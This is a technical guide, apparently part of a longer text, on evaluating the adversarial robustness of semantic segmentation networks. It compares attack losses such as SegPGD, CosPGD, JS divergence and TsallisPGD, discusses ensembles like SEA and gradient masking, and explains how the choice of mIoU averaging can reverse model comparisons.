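Let p be the probability the model gives a pixel's correct class. Suppose that after 50 iterations, 60% of an image's pixels are wrong, each with p = 0.01, and the other 40% are right, each with p = 0.9. The average loss is 2.81. After 100 iterations, the wrong pixels have p = 0.0001 and the right ones have p = 0.95. The average loss has nearly doubled to 5.55, but accuracy is still 40%, and the right pixels have become harder to flip. If the wrong pixels keep the same labels, mIoU doesn't change either.

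Gu and colleagues recorded this split while attacking an adversarially trained PSPNet on VOC, where the wrongly labelled pixels accounted for most of the loss. They argue that attacks using cross-entropy take so many iterations because the small gains on correct pixels have to accumulate before any labels change. They therefore judge convergence by the share of misclassified pixels instead of the loss.

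Evaluators should plot loss, mIoU and pixel accuracy together against the iteration count. It also helps to split the loss into one sum for correctly classified pixels and one for misclassified pixels, which takes almost no extra computation because the attack already computes every pixel's loss. If the total loss rises while accuracy stays flat, and the growth comes from the misclassified pixels, the loss function is probably the problem. If the sum for the correctly classified pixels is also rising slowly, a longer run may still flip some of them.

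This problem can also affect APGD. Its rule counts any rise in the loss as progress, so it may keep a large step size or return to an image with a high loss but few misclassified pixels. Saving the image with the lowest pixel accuracy, as well as the one with the highest loss, avoids the second error.

The evaluator can confirm the diagnosis by changing only the loss. Matyasko and colleagues tested the adversarially trained UPerNet at 12/255 this way. They ran APGD with six losses under the same settings, and the five alternatives ended at least 8 points below cross-entropy's 23.2%.

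### Stuck in a poor region

If the loss has stopped rising too, the attack may have reached a local peak, where no small change to the image raises the loss even though a much more damaging image exists elsewhere within the perturbation limit. An evaluator could run more iterations, restart from other random points, or start outside the limit and move inward.

Croce and colleagues use the last option, which they call progressive radius reduction. They adapted it from an attack on classifiers in a different norm. It runs APGD at 2ε, then 1.5ε, then ε, and splits the iterations between the three stages in the ratio 3:3:4. For a limit of 8 grey levels and 300 iterations, this means:

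1. Run 90 iterations with a limit of 16 grey levels.
2. Take the best image, clip every change to 12 grey levels, and run 90 iterations with that limit.
3. Take the best image again, clip every change to 8 grey levels, and run the last 120 iterations with the true limit.

The wider box gives the attack more room to flip pixels that require conflicting perturbations. Clipping undoes some of these flips, but the next stage may still have a better starting point than an attack confined to the smaller box would reach. Only images from the final stage count towards the score. If the code keeps the most damaging image from the whole run, that image's perturbation may be up to twice the stated limit.

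Croce and colleagues compared three ways to use 300 iterations on an adversarially trained UPerNet for VOC: one run at a fixed radius, three random restarts of 100 iterations each, and one run with radius reduction. They tested several losses at 8/255 and 12/255. Radius reduction gave the lowest pixel accuracy in almost every case, and the improvement was large at 12/255. They report that it also gave the lowest mIoU in every case.

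Restarts are a weaker choice partly because each one has to repeat the early progress. Close agreement between them is also weak evidence that a plateau is the worst case, because runs that share an optimiser and a loss can all stop short in the same way. In Croce's stability test, the standard deviation of the scores over three random seeds was at most 0.4 points for every attack and limit, yet at 12/255 the choice of loss alone made a difference of several points.

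Two results suggest how much an attack can gain from better optimisation. At a perturbation limit of 12/255, Croce and colleagues reduced mIoU to 28.9% with 100 iterations of APGD, using cross-entropy and a fixed limit. On what appears to be the same model, Matyasko and colleagues reached 23.2% with 300 iterations and radius reduction, which is 5.7 points lower for three times the computation. Changing the loss then lowered mIoU by up to another 13.5 points without further computation, so the loss is the first thing to change when time is short.

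### Masked gradients

Gradient masking can also flatten the mIoU curve. When the gradients are zero, the perturbation stops changing, which is easy to detect. Misleading gradients are harder to detect because the perturbation keeps changing without approaching the most damaging images.

Halmosi and Jelasity's tests on DDC-AT help to separate this from an optimiser problem. With 120 iterations on Cityscapes, they got these mIoU scores:

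| Attack | DDC-AT | Trained on attacked images only |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 14.3 | 11.3 |
| Adam, cross-entropy | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Adam, cross-entropy plus a term that disrupts the backbone's features | 0.5 | 13.8 |

Replacing signed steps with the Adam optimiser lowered DDC-AT's score by only 1.3 points. Adding the term for the backbone's features as well lowered it by another 12.4 points, almost to zero. The standard adversarially trained model from Xu and colleagues behaved the same way and fell to 0.7%.

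The added term did not help against a PSPNet trained only on attacked images. DDC-AT and the standard model had both trained on half-clean batches. Halmosi and Jelasity suggest, as a hypothesis to investigate, that training on such batches leads a network to obscure the gradients that PGD uses. If cross-entropy's bias towards lost pixels were the whole explanation, the added term should probably have helped against the model trained only on attacked images too.

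Their results with minimum-norm attacks support the hypothesis. On a significant share of images, ALMAProx failed to make the half-clean models misclassify 99% of pixels, but it succeeded against the models trained only on attacked images. DAG, normally the weaker attack, did better than ALMAProx on the half-clean models. When a weaker attack does better than a stronger one, the stronger attack's failure is more likely due to poor gradients than to real robustness.

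Croce and colleagues use a quicker check: they widen the limit ε. Accuracy on their models kept falling as ε grew, which they took as evidence that the gradients were still informative. A score that stays flat as ε grows is a clear warning, but a falling score is weaker evidence because it rules out completely useless gradients, not partly misleading ones.

### A model that holds at this limit

Some plateaus do reflect the model. The best evidence for this is agreement between attacks that would be likely to fail in different ways. For the adversarially trained UPerNet on VOC, which scores 75.2% on clean images, Matyasko and colleagues' six losses can be set beside an ensemble from Croce that keeps the most damaging of several attacks on each image:

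| Limit | Cross-entropy | Range over six losses | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 65.5 | 64.7 to 65.8 | 64.9 |
| 8/255 | 45.8 | 39.0 to 45.8 | 34.6 |
| 12/255 | 23.2 | 9.7 to 23.2 | 5.5 |

At 4/255, the mIoU scores from the six losses differ by at most 1.1 points, and the ensemble does not lower the score further. The simplest explanation is that the model keeps about 65% mIoU at this limit, although all of these attacks follow gradients and could miss the same stronger perturbations. At 12/255, a single run with cross-entropy would have overstated mIoU more than fourfold.

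Cross-entropy does well at 4/255, probably because about 89% of the pixels are still correct and few misclassified pixels distort the update. As the limit grows, more pixels are misclassified and their influence on the gradient increases. Evaluators who have checked the attack at a small limit should therefore check it again at the largest one.

### What convergence shows

The clearest sweep of iteration counts is by Croce and colleagues, who ran the ensemble on the same UPerNet with 50, 100, 200, 300 and 500 iterations per attack. Accuracy and mIoU fell substantially between 50 and 300 iterations, but only by about 0.1 points from 300 to 500, at both 8/255 and 12/255, so the team chose 300.

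That number comes from one model, attacked using APGD with radius reduction and the losses in the ensemble, so 300 iterations may not be enough for BIM with a fixed step size or for a defence that masks its gradients. A sweep with APGD needs a separate run for each value of n, because the checkpoints and the three stages depend on the planned length. The image after 100 iterations of a 300-iteration run is therefore not the result of a 100-iteration attack, and with radius reduction it may still exceed the limit. With BIM at a fixed step size, one long run gives the whole curve.

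A converged curve shows that more iterations no longer lower mIoU for this optimiser, loss and set of starting points, but a worse perturbation may still exist within the limit. A report can state convergence by giving the change in mIoU with the iteration counts, optimiser and loss, for example: "Doubling the iterations from 300 to 600 lowered mIoU by 0.2 points for APGD with this loss."

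## Making the attack stronger: losses for many pixels and ensembles of attacks

When an attack uses cross-entropy as its loss, the pixels it has already flipped influence its next step the most. Since 2022, researchers have proposed several losses that give more influence to pixels the model still labels correctly. Most of them leave the rest of the attack unchanged and multiply each pixel's cross-entropy by a weight. This weight is calculated from logits the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation to each iteration.

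### A weight for each pixel

Let p be the probability that the model gives to a pixel's correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's logit has size 1 − p. Multiplying the pixel's loss by a weight w changes this to w · (1 − p), which is the pixel's influence on the next step before the network's derivatives are taken into account.

SegPGD, the attack by Gu and colleagues, sets the weight by whether the pixel is correct at iteration t of T:

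λ = (t − 1) / (2T), with w = 1 − λ for correct pixels and w = λ for wrong ones

In the first iteration, the loss counts only the pixels that the model classifies correctly. The weight on misclassified pixels then increases gradually, because an attack that ignores them may return them to the correct label while it flips others. By the last iteration, the weights on both groups are close to one half, so the attack is nearly ordinary PGD with cross-entropy.

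CosPGD uses the cosine similarity between the model's output at the pixel and the correct label. Croce and colleagues write its weight as

w = σ(u_y) / ‖σ(u)‖₂

where u is the vector of the pixel's logits, u_y is the logit of the correct class and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes each logit into the range from 0 to 1. For two classes whose logits are equal and opposite, this simplifies to √p. With more classes, the weight also depends on the general level of the logits. Adding the same constant to all of a pixel's logits changes neither its probabilities nor its label, but it does change w. If all 21 logits on VOC are large and positive, every pixel gets a weight of about 1/√21, or 0.22, and CosPGD behaves like plain cross-entropy.

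Croce and colleagues introduced a loss based on the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, a bounded measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here one distribution is the model's prediction and the other puts all its probability on the correct class. From their gradient, the weight is

w = ½ · p · ln(1 + 1/p)

This falls to zero as p does, so a pixel that is already confidently misclassified automatically has almost no effect on the attack. The same property makes the loss a poor choice for training, where the most confident mistakes need the largest corrections.

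Their masked cross-entropy simply sets w to 1 for correctly classified pixels and 0 for misclassified ones. Misclassified pixels then stop contributing to the gradient, so later steps can push them back across the decision boundary, and the attack may oscillate. The mask also makes the loss a misleading measure of progress for APGD, because a pixel's contribution drops from 0.69 to 0 when it flips at p = 0.5. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when they compute the gradient. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, use a softer mask that drops a misclassified pixel only once the model gives its wrong class a probability of at least 75%. Pixels just across the boundary stay in the loss, which makes them less likely to flip back.

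TsallisPGD, which Matyasko and colleagues published in May 2026, replaces cross-entropy with a family of losses that depend on a parameter q:

L_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q), with w = p^(1−q)

The loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches 1 and equals 1 − p at q = 0. Lower values of q give more weight to pixels that the model labels correctly with high confidence.

Take three pixels in a two-class problem: a confident one with p = 0.95, a borderline one with p = 0.55 and a lost one with p = 0.01. If all three respond equally strongly to a colour value, they share the pull on it as follows:

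| Loss | Weight: confident | Weight: borderline | Weight: lost | Share of the pull: confident / borderline / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3% / 30% / 66% |
| SegPGD, first iteration | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10% / 90% / 0% |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 6% / 54% / 40% |
| CosPGD | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 10% / 69% / 21% |
| JS divergence | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 10% / 76% / 14% |
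| Masked cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10% / 90% / 0% |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 16% / 81% / 3% |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.000001 | 36% / 64% / 0% |

Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so only the ratios within a row matter. Masking removes the lost pixel but leaves the confident pixel with only a ninth of the borderline pixel's weight. Among these losses, only Tsallis with a negative q raises this ratio well above a ninth.

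### Where the pull peaks

For the Tsallis loss, the pull is proportional to p^(1−q) · (1 − p). Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives (1 − q)/p = 1/(1 − p), so the pull is strongest at

p* = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

The peak is at 0.75 for q = −2, at 0.5 for q = 0 and at 0.33 for q = 0.5. The other losses fit on the same scale. In the two-class case, the CosPGD weight of √p is exactly the Tsallis weight for q = 0.5, and the pull of the JS loss peaks at about 0.32.

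The results of Matyasko and colleagues bear out the match for JS. They ran 300 iterations with several fixed values of q on the adversarially trained UPerNet for VOC:

| q | Peak of the pull | 4/255: accuracy / mIoU | 8/255: accuracy / mIoU | 12/255: accuracy / mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.80 | 90.0 / 67.7 | 76.4 / 43.5 | 32.3 / 10.6 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 89.7 / 67.0 | 75.1 / 41.9 | 31.6 / 10.2 |
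| −1 | 0.67 | 89.3 / 66.1 | 73.9 / 40.5 | 31.5 / 10.2 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 88.9 / 65.2 | 73.1 / 40.0 | 34.2 / 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 88.8 / 64.9 | 73.9 / 41.4 | 38.5 / 15.0 |
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 0 | 89.0 / 65.5 | 77.4 / 46.1 | 52.4 / 22.9 |
| Best of several q per image | – | 88.6 / 64.4 | 71.2 / 36.3 | 27.2 / 7.3 |

In a separate run on the same model, the JS loss gave scores within 0.2 points of those in the q = 0.5 row at every limit. An evaluator who has run one will probably learn little from the other.

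At 12/255, pixel accuracy is 52.4% with plain cross-entropy and 31.5% with the best fixed q. The best q for accuracy falls as the limit grows, from 0.5 at 4/255 to 0 at 8/255 and −1 at 12/255. Croce and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own losses, where JS did better at small limits and masking at large ones. They conjectured that under a wide limit, the attack can ignore flipped pixels because it can push them so far past the boundary that they are unlikely to return. Under a narrow limit, they suggested, most flipped pixels stay close to the boundary and need some weight in the loss to stay flipped.

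Because no single q was best everywhere, Matyasko and colleagues change it during the attack. They tried six linear schedules on held-out images and kept the one that runs from −2 to 1, so the attack starts by targeting confident pixels and ends with ordinary cross-entropy. They combine this with radius reduction, which uses wider limits for the first 60% of the iterations. If q rises evenly over all 300 iterations, it has already reached −0.2 when the true limit takes effect, so the attack targets the most confident pixels only while the limits are wider.

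As the schedule raises q, the loss grows even if the image stays the same. For a lost pixel with p = 0.01, the loss is 0.33 at q = −2, 0.99 at q = 0 and 4.6 at q = 1. APGD could wrongly count this increase as progress. Recomputing the best previous image's loss with the current q avoids the error.

### Aiming at mIoU image by image

All of these losses treat the pixels of a large class and a small one alike, so they aim at pixel accuracy. Because the usual mIoU pools the whole test set, an attack on a single image can't optimise it directly. Croce and colleagues get around this with an upper bound. For class s, let TP_s be the number of correctly labelled pixels, FP_s the pixels wrongly given that label, and FN_s the pixels of the class that the model misses. The class has N_s = TP_s + FN_s pixels in total, and

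IoU_s = TP_s / (TP_s + FP_s + FN_s) ≤ TP_s / (TP_s + FN_s) = TP_s / N_s

Leaving FP_s out of the denominator can only make the fraction larger. The right-hand side is the accuracy on class s alone, so averaging over the K classes gives

mIoU ≤ (1/K) Σ_s TP_s / N_s

The right-hand side is class-balanced accuracy, a sum over correct pixels in which each pixel of class s contributes 1/(K · N_s), regardless of the other images. An attack can therefore lower it one image at a time. The class-balanced masked loss does this by dividing each correct pixel's cross-entropy by N_s. Croce and colleagues take the class sizes from the training set, so the attack uses no information about the test set.

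The street scene used earlier has 6,000 road pixels, 3,800 building pixels and 200 person pixels, so the balanced loss gives a person pixel 30 times the weight of a road pixel. When an attack makes the model label every person pixel as road, class-balanced accuracy is 66.7% and mIoU is 65.6%, so the bound is tight in this example.

Class-balanced accuracy tracks mIoU less closely when wrong labels land on a small class. Suppose an attack flips 200 road pixels. mIoU is 97.2% if they become building, but 82.2% if they become person, because they halve the IoU of that class. Class-balanced accuracy is 98.9% in both cases. The balanced loss only lowers the probability of the correct class, so it doesn't steer pixels towards the labels that would reduce mIoU most.

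The balanced loss still gave the lowest mIoU of five single attacks in 15 of the 18 settings that Croce and colleagues tested, but it lowers pixel accuracy less. On the UPerNet for VOC at 12/255, it reduced mIoU to 6.7% and accuracy to 36.9%, while the unbalanced masked loss reduced them to 10.3% and 31.5%. At 4/255, it was the weakest of the five attacks on both measures.

### Results with 300 iterations each

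Matyasko and colleagues ran six losses on seven models at three limits each, with the same optimiser, number of iterations and random start. The table gives their results for three adversarially trained models, including Segmenter, which is built on a vision transformer. Results are shown as pixel accuracy / mIoU in per cent. The last row comes from Croce and colleagues, who also used 300 iterations of APGD with radius reduction, apparently on the same models.

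| Loss | VOC, UPerNet, 8/255 | VOC, UPerNet, 12/255 | ADE20K, UPerNet, 8/255 | ADE20K, Segmenter, 8/255 | Average rank over 21 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.2 / 45.8 | 53.1 / 23.2 | 35.2 / 8.9 | 39.8 / 9.4 | 5.95 / 5.86 |
| SegPGD | 73.0 / 39.1 | 35.9 / 11.6 | 28.4 / 7.2 | 34.3 / 7.5 | 4.05 / 3.52 |
| CosPGD | 73.1 / 40.1 | 34.6 / 12.6 | 27.6 / 7.0 | 34.0 / 7.6 | 2.81 / 2.57 |
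| JS divergence | 74.0 / 41.5 | 38.4 / 15.2 | 28.4 / 7.3 | 34.4 / 7.7 | 3.71 / 3.86 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 73.8 / 40.4 | 31.5 / 10.1 | 28.5 / 7.5 | 36.0 / 8.5 | 2.43 / 2.76 |
| TsallisPGD, q from −2 to 1 | 72.8 / 39.0 | 30.7 / 9.7 | 27.5 / 7.1 | 34.0 / 7.6 | 1.38 / 1.57 |
| Class-balanced masked | 77.4 / 38.4 | 36.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 5.3 | 37.8 / 5.6 | – |

TsallisPGD has the best average rank on both scores. Counting ties, it comes first in 16 of the 21 settings for accuracy and 13 for mIoU.

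The five accuracy settings that it loses are all on PSPNets, and masked cross-entropy wins each by 0.1 to 1.4 points. Three are on Cityscapes (the undefended model at 0.25/255 and the DDC-AT model at 0.5/255 and 1/255), and two are on VOC (the undefended and DDC-AT models at 0.5/255). For mIoU, it loses at all three limits on the DDC-AT model for Cityscapes, at 0.25/255 on the undefended Cityscapes model, at one limit on each of the two VOC PSPNets, and at 8/255 on both ADE20K models, where SegPGD or CosPGD wins by 0.1 points.

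Many of these gaps are small, which the ranks don't show because a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of ten. Matyasko and colleagues report plain cross-entropy in two tables, and the results for the same attack on the same model differ by up to 1.6 points of accuracy and one point of mIoU. Many of the differences among the five newer losses are no larger than that. However, their advantage over plain cross-entropy is much larger on most models once the limit is large enough to do serious damage.

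Their comparison also leaves out the class-balanced loss, the only one designed for mIoU. In the tests by Croce and colleagues, attacks with this loss produce a lower mIoU than TsallisPGD in seven of nine settings, across the three adversarially trained models in the table and limits from 4/255 to 12/255. TsallisPGD's best average rank for mIoU is therefore only relative to losses that aim at accuracy. Neither paper combines Tsallis weights with class weights, although doing so would take one extra division per pixel.

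### Why CosPGD changes places with SegPGD

In Croce and colleagues' tests, CosPGD did no better than SegPGD in any of the 18 settings. In the 2026 comparison it has the better average rank on both scores. On the VOC UPerNet at 12/255, the two sets of results look like this:

| Attack, 300 iterations | Croce and colleagues: accuracy / mIoU | Matyasko and colleagues: accuracy / mIoU |
|---|---|---|
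| SegPGD | 45.3 / 15.8 | 35.9 / 11.6 |
| CosPGD | 56.6 / 26.4 | 34.6 / 12.6 |
| JS divergence | 38.6 / 15.1 | 38.4 / 15.2 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5 / 10.3 | 31.5 / 10.1 |

JS and masked cross-entropy each score almost the same in both papers, so the model and the scoring must be nearly identical. The scores for SegPGD and CosPGD differ because Croce and colleagues ran them with ordinary PGD at a fixed step size, without radius reduction, but used APGD for their own losses. They chose the step size with a small search at 4/255 and 8/255 and extrapolated it to the other limits. Matyasko and colleagues used the better optimiser for every loss.

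The code may also differ. Croce and colleagues had no public code for either attack, so they wrote their own versions from the two papers and correspondence with the developers of CosPGD. Since the optimiser and the code both changed, we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

Croce and colleagues kept the image with the highest loss at the end of each run, which could have hurt CosPGD in particular. In the two-class case, CosPGD's weighted loss at a pixel is −√p · ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. As p decreases, this loss peaks at 0.74 when p = 0.135, then falls to 0.46 at p = 0.01 and 0.22 at p = 0.001. If they used this loss to select the image, they could have discarded a more damaged image in favour of a less damaged one. CosPGD code should choose its final image by pixel accuracy or unweighted cross-entropy. It should also treat the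 weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, because otherwise the attack pushes p back up towards 0.135 at pixels where it is already lower.

Croce and colleagues claim that their ensemble of attacks improves on CosPGD by up to 28.5 points of accuracy and 20.9 of mIoU, but these figures come from a comparison with this weaker version. On the same model, the ensemble leads CosPGD with the better optimiser by 6.5 points of accuracy and 7.1 of mIoU.

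### Attacks that follow regions or confidence

Two newer attacks use more information about each pixel than its current label. Zhang, Shi and colleagues, in *RP-PGD* (2025), also take its history into account. At iteration i of N, they sort the pixels into three regions with different weights:

- Pixels that the model has labelled correctly at every iteration so far have weight (2N − i)/2N.
- Pixels that the attack has flipped at least once have weight (i − 1)/2N, even if they have since returned to the correct label.
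- Pixels that were already wrong on the clean image have weight 1/2N throughout.

The last weight is based on an experiment with a PSPNet on VOC, in which fewer than 1% of the initially wrong pixels changed to the correct label during 100 iterations of PGD. SegPGD gives these pixels a growing share of the weight in its loss, while RP-PGD gives them almost none.

The weight for flipped pixels is harder to justify early in the run. Zhang and colleagues want to stop these pixels from returning to the correct label. But at iteration 10 of 300, RP-PGD gives a pixel that has flipped and returned a weight of only 0.015, whereas SegPGD would give it 0.985 because it is correct again. RP-PGD therefore does little to flip such pixels again until later in the run.

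RP-PGD also attacks the network's internal features. For each class, it averages the feature vectors of the pixels that have always been classified correctly, then makes the averages of different classes more similar. The total loss is 75% region loss and 25% feature loss. In Halmosi and Jelasity's tests, a different kind of feature term brought the half-clean Cityscapes models' scores close to zero, where cross-entropy alone had stalled. The feature term is therefore the more promising part of the loss against a defence that may mask its gradients.

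EroSeg, from *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (January 2026), starts with the pixels that are easiest to flip. At iteration t it attacks only correct pixels whose confidence is below a threshold:

τ_t = 1 − 0.2 · e^(−0.8t)

EroSeg also gives foreground pixels 0.7 of the weight and background pixels 0.3. Flipped pixels are meant to weaken the evidence that the network uses to label their neighbours. TsallisPGD works in the opposite order, starting with confident pixels, but the two differ less than this suggests because EroSeg's threshold rises quickly, from 0.91 at the first iteration to 0.98 at the third and 0.996 at the fifth. In a run of 50 iterations or more, EroSeg is therefore mostly masked cross-entropy with extra weight on the foreground.

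The published tests of EroSeg used at most 50 iterations. On VOC, it did more damage than PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD at every iteration count tested. The comparison doesn't include JS, masked cross-entropy or any ensemble, and the attacked models appear to be undefended. Longer attacks had already brought undefended PSPNets close to zero at much smaller perturbation limits, so the results show that EroSeg is fast but are little evidence of how it would do against a robust model.

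Both papers also use their attacks for adversarial training and report more robust models. The evidence for EroSeg is weak. On VOC, a DeepLabv3 trained with seven EroSeg steps kept 39.9% mIoU under 10 iterations of PGD and 26.6% under 20, compared with 38.0% and 25.1% for the corresponding model trained with PGD. EroSeg's lead at 20 iterations is only 1.5 points, and both scores were still falling, by about 13 points when the iterations doubled. Croce and colleagues tried their own losses in adversarial training and found no improvement over cross-entropy, so a better loss for attacking a model isn't necessarily better for training it.

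### SEA: three losses and a search for the lowest mIoU

Croce and colleagues call their ensemble the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). It runs masked cross-entropy, its class-balanced version and the JS loss for 300 iterations each. For pixel accuracy, it keeps the result with the fewest correct pixels on each image. For mIoU the choice is harder, because changing the result for one image changes the pooled counts for every class. SEA searches for a good combination:

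1. For every image, start with the attack that has the lowest mIoU over the whole test set.
2. Go through the images in random order. For each one, switch to another attack's result if this lowers the test-set mIoU.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full round brings no improvement, which usually takes 5 to 10 rounds.

The search uses only the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives for each class, image and attack. It doesn't run the model, so it takes a negligible share of the total time.

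On the VOC UPerNet, Croce and colleagues also scored each pair of losses:

| Losses combined | 8/255: accuracy / mIoU | 12/255: accuracy / mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Best single loss for each score | 73.9 / 38.4 | 31.5 / 6.7 |
| Masked + JS | 72.2 / 35.2 | 29.4 / 6.0 |
| Masked + balanced | 73.2 / 35.1 | 31.6 / 5.6 |
| JS + balanced | 73.0 / 34.7 | 32.6 / 5.6 |
| All three (SEA) | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

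Using only the JS and balanced losses brings mIoU within 0.1 points of the full ensemble's result with two thirds of the compute. Adding the third loss still strengthens the attack when it is measured by accuracy.

The pair without the balanced loss, masked cross-entropy and JS, leaves 35.2% mIoU at 8/255, compared with 40.6% and 41.3% for the two losses separately. Combining them lowers accuracy by less than two points. Much of the ensemble's advantage in mIoU therefore comes from the search, which can pick whichever result hurts the small classes most. A single attack produces only one result, so its mIoU isn't directly comparable with an ensemble's. The fixed-q runs of Matyasko and colleagues show the same effect. At 12/255, no single q lowered mIoU below 10.2%, but combining several runs with SEA's selection method lowered it to 7.3%.

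SEA uses only white-box gradients, and Croce and colleagues warn that it may overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks them. As a partial check, they tested their own Segmenter for ADE20K on adversarial images made with two less robust versions of the network. At 8/255, the stronger of these two attacks left 63.1% accuracy and 23.8% mIoU, while SEA left 33.3% and 5.4%, so the test gave no sign of masked gradients.

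### Ten attacks on each image

The ten-attack ensemble of Halmosi and colleagues is larger and more varied:

- four attacks from the 2023 preprint version of SEA, which use the JS loss, masked cross-entropy, the SegPGD loss and a masked loss on rescaled logits
- three minimum-norm attacks, ALMAProx, PDPGD and DAG, with DAG at two step sizes
- two attacks of their own, PAdam-CE and PAdam-Cos, which take 200 steps with the Adam optimiser

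The preprint and the published version of SEA share only two losses, so a report should say which version it used. The word "balanced" also changes meaning, from the balance between correct and wrong pixels in the preprint to the balance between classes in the published version.

PAdam-CE uses plain cross-entropy. PAdam-Cos minimises the cosine similarity between all the image's logits and the correct labels. It doesn't use the softmax, so its gradient lacks the factor 1 − p, which is close to zero where the model is nearly certain. This may be why it does well on undefended models, whose correct predictions are often close to certain.

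These are the results, in per cent, for DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes at 8/255. The score is the mIoU of each image, averaged over all images. "Half attacked" means that half of each training batch was attacked and the other half was clean.

| Attack | No defence | PGD training, half attacked | PGD training, all attacked | SegPGD training, all attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 51.18 | 48.28 | 33.37 | 32.68 |
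| PAdam-CE | 1.39 | 0.31 | 20.66 | **23.11** |
| PAdam-Cos | **0.00** | **0.30** | 22.58 | 25.40 |
| JS divergence | 0.67 | 0.58 | **17.15** | 25.14 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 1.51 | 0.67 | 18.13 | 26.23 |
| Masked loss on rescaled logits | 1.53 | 0.62 | 20.95 | 28.41 |
| SegPGD loss | 1.73 | 1.20 | 17.74 | 25.48 |
| ALMAProx | 1.87 | 1.73 | 30.86 | 30.53 |
| PDPGD | 1.48 | 9.88 | 32.34 | 31.87 |
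| DAG, step 0.003 | 1.04 | 13.24 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
| DAG, step 0.001 | 5.48 | 35.25 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
| All ten, best per image | 0.00 | 0.01 | 15.86 | 21.82 |

(The supplement prints the same figures with several attack names swapped. The main table, used here, fits the paper's own discussion of which attacks did best.)

The strongest single attack is PAdam-Cos on the first two models, JS on the third and PAdam-CE on the fourth. On both models trained only on attacked images, the ensemble lowers the score 1.3 points further than its best single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images. Testing the last two models with JS alone would have put them eight points apart instead of six.

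The last column gives a reason to keep cross-entropy among the losses. On the model trained with SegPGD, plain cross-entropy with Adam did more damage than any of the losses designed for segmentation. Training with one pixel weighting may have made the model more resistant to similar weightings, but the difference in optimiser could also explain the result.

The minimum-norm attacks add little on the models trained only on attacked images. DAG has no effect on these models because Halmosi and colleagues shrink any perturbation that exceeds the limit. When testing such models, an evaluator could leave out these four attacks at first and use the time to try more losses or optimisers.

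### What an ensemble costs

Papers on these attacks mostly report computation as a number of iterations. SEA needs 900 gradient computations per image. The ten attacks need up to about 3,000, if PDPGD runs for 500 iterations as ALMAProx does. The earlier estimate for a DeepLabV3+ on full-size Cityscapes images was a third of a second per iteration. At that rate, SEA would take about 40 hours for the 500 validation images, and the ten attacks would take more than five days. Halmosi and colleagues halved the width and height of the images, which cuts the number of pixels to a quarter.

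Evaluators can save much of this time by first running the large set of attacks on a few dozen images and recording which attack works best on each. They can then run only those attacks on the whole test set. They have to repeat the selection for each model and each limit, since the best attack depends on both.

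## Choosing and computing the score: how mIoU is averaged changes the verdict

After running the attacks, an evaluator must turn one or more attacked masks per image into a score, and the choice of average can reverse a comparison between two models. On VOC at 8/255, Halmosi and colleagues measured 32.7% mIoU for an adversarially trained UPerNet and 5.9% for an adversarially trained PSPNet when they pooled the pixel counts of the whole test set. When they scored each image separately and averaged the results, the UPerNet had 12.9% and the PSPNet had 13.3%.

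### Pooling the counts or averaging the images

With TP_cn, FP_cn and FN_cn as the true positives, false positives and false negatives for class c in image n, and with N images and C classes, the two scores are:

class-wise mIoU = (1/C) Σ_c [ Σ_n TP_cn / Σ_n (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn) ]

image-wise mIoU = (1/N) Σ_n (1/C) Σ_c [ TP_cn / (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn) ]

Halmosi et al. use the names CmIoU and NmIoU for the two ways of averaging mIoU. The class-wise version, CmIoU, is the usual one, and Xu et al., Gu et al. and Croce et al. all report it.

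Suppose a test set has two images of 10,000 pixels each. Image A shows a large bird of 5,000 pixels, image B shows a small bird of 200 pixels, and everything else is background. Under attack, model P labels the whole small bird as background, while model Q labels 1,500 pixels of the large bird as background. Both models label every other pixel correctly.

| | Model P (small bird lost) | Model Q (30% of large bird lost) |
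|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 99.0% | 92.5% |
| Pooled IoU, bird | 96.2% | 71.2% |
| Pooled IoU, background | 98.7% | 90.8% |
| **Class-wise mIoU** | 97.4% | 81.0% |
| mIoU of image A | 100% | 73.5% |
| mIoU of image B | 49.0% | 100% |
| **Image-wise mIoU** | 74.5% | 86.7% |

P is ahead by 16 points class-wise and behind by 12 image-wise. The class-wise score pools pixels from both images, so each bird counts in proportion to its area and the small one makes up less than 4% of its class. Image-wise averaging gives both images the same weight, but a small bird in the same image as a large one would still count for little because their pixels are pooled.

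### Classes that an image does not contain

A picture of a bird contains two of the 21 VOC classes. If the model also predicts only those two, the IoU of the other 19 is 0/0, and the image-wise formula has no value until the evaluator decides what to do with them. There are four options:

- Count them as 0. A perfect mask then scores only 2/21, or 9.5%.
- Count them as 1. A mask with bird and background swapped then scores 90.5%.
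- Average only over classes that occur in the ground truth or the prediction.
- Average only over classes that occur in the ground truth.

Halmosi and colleagues don't state their rule, but their VOC scores reach 77% on clean images and 0.00% under attack, which practically rules out the first two. The other two differ in how they treat false alarms. If a model labels ten background pixels of image B as "boat" and gets the rest right, the image scores 99.9% over the ground-truth classes. If the average also includes "boat", with an IoU of zero, the score drops to 66.6%. Attacks often produce stray labels, so a report needs to state which rule it uses.

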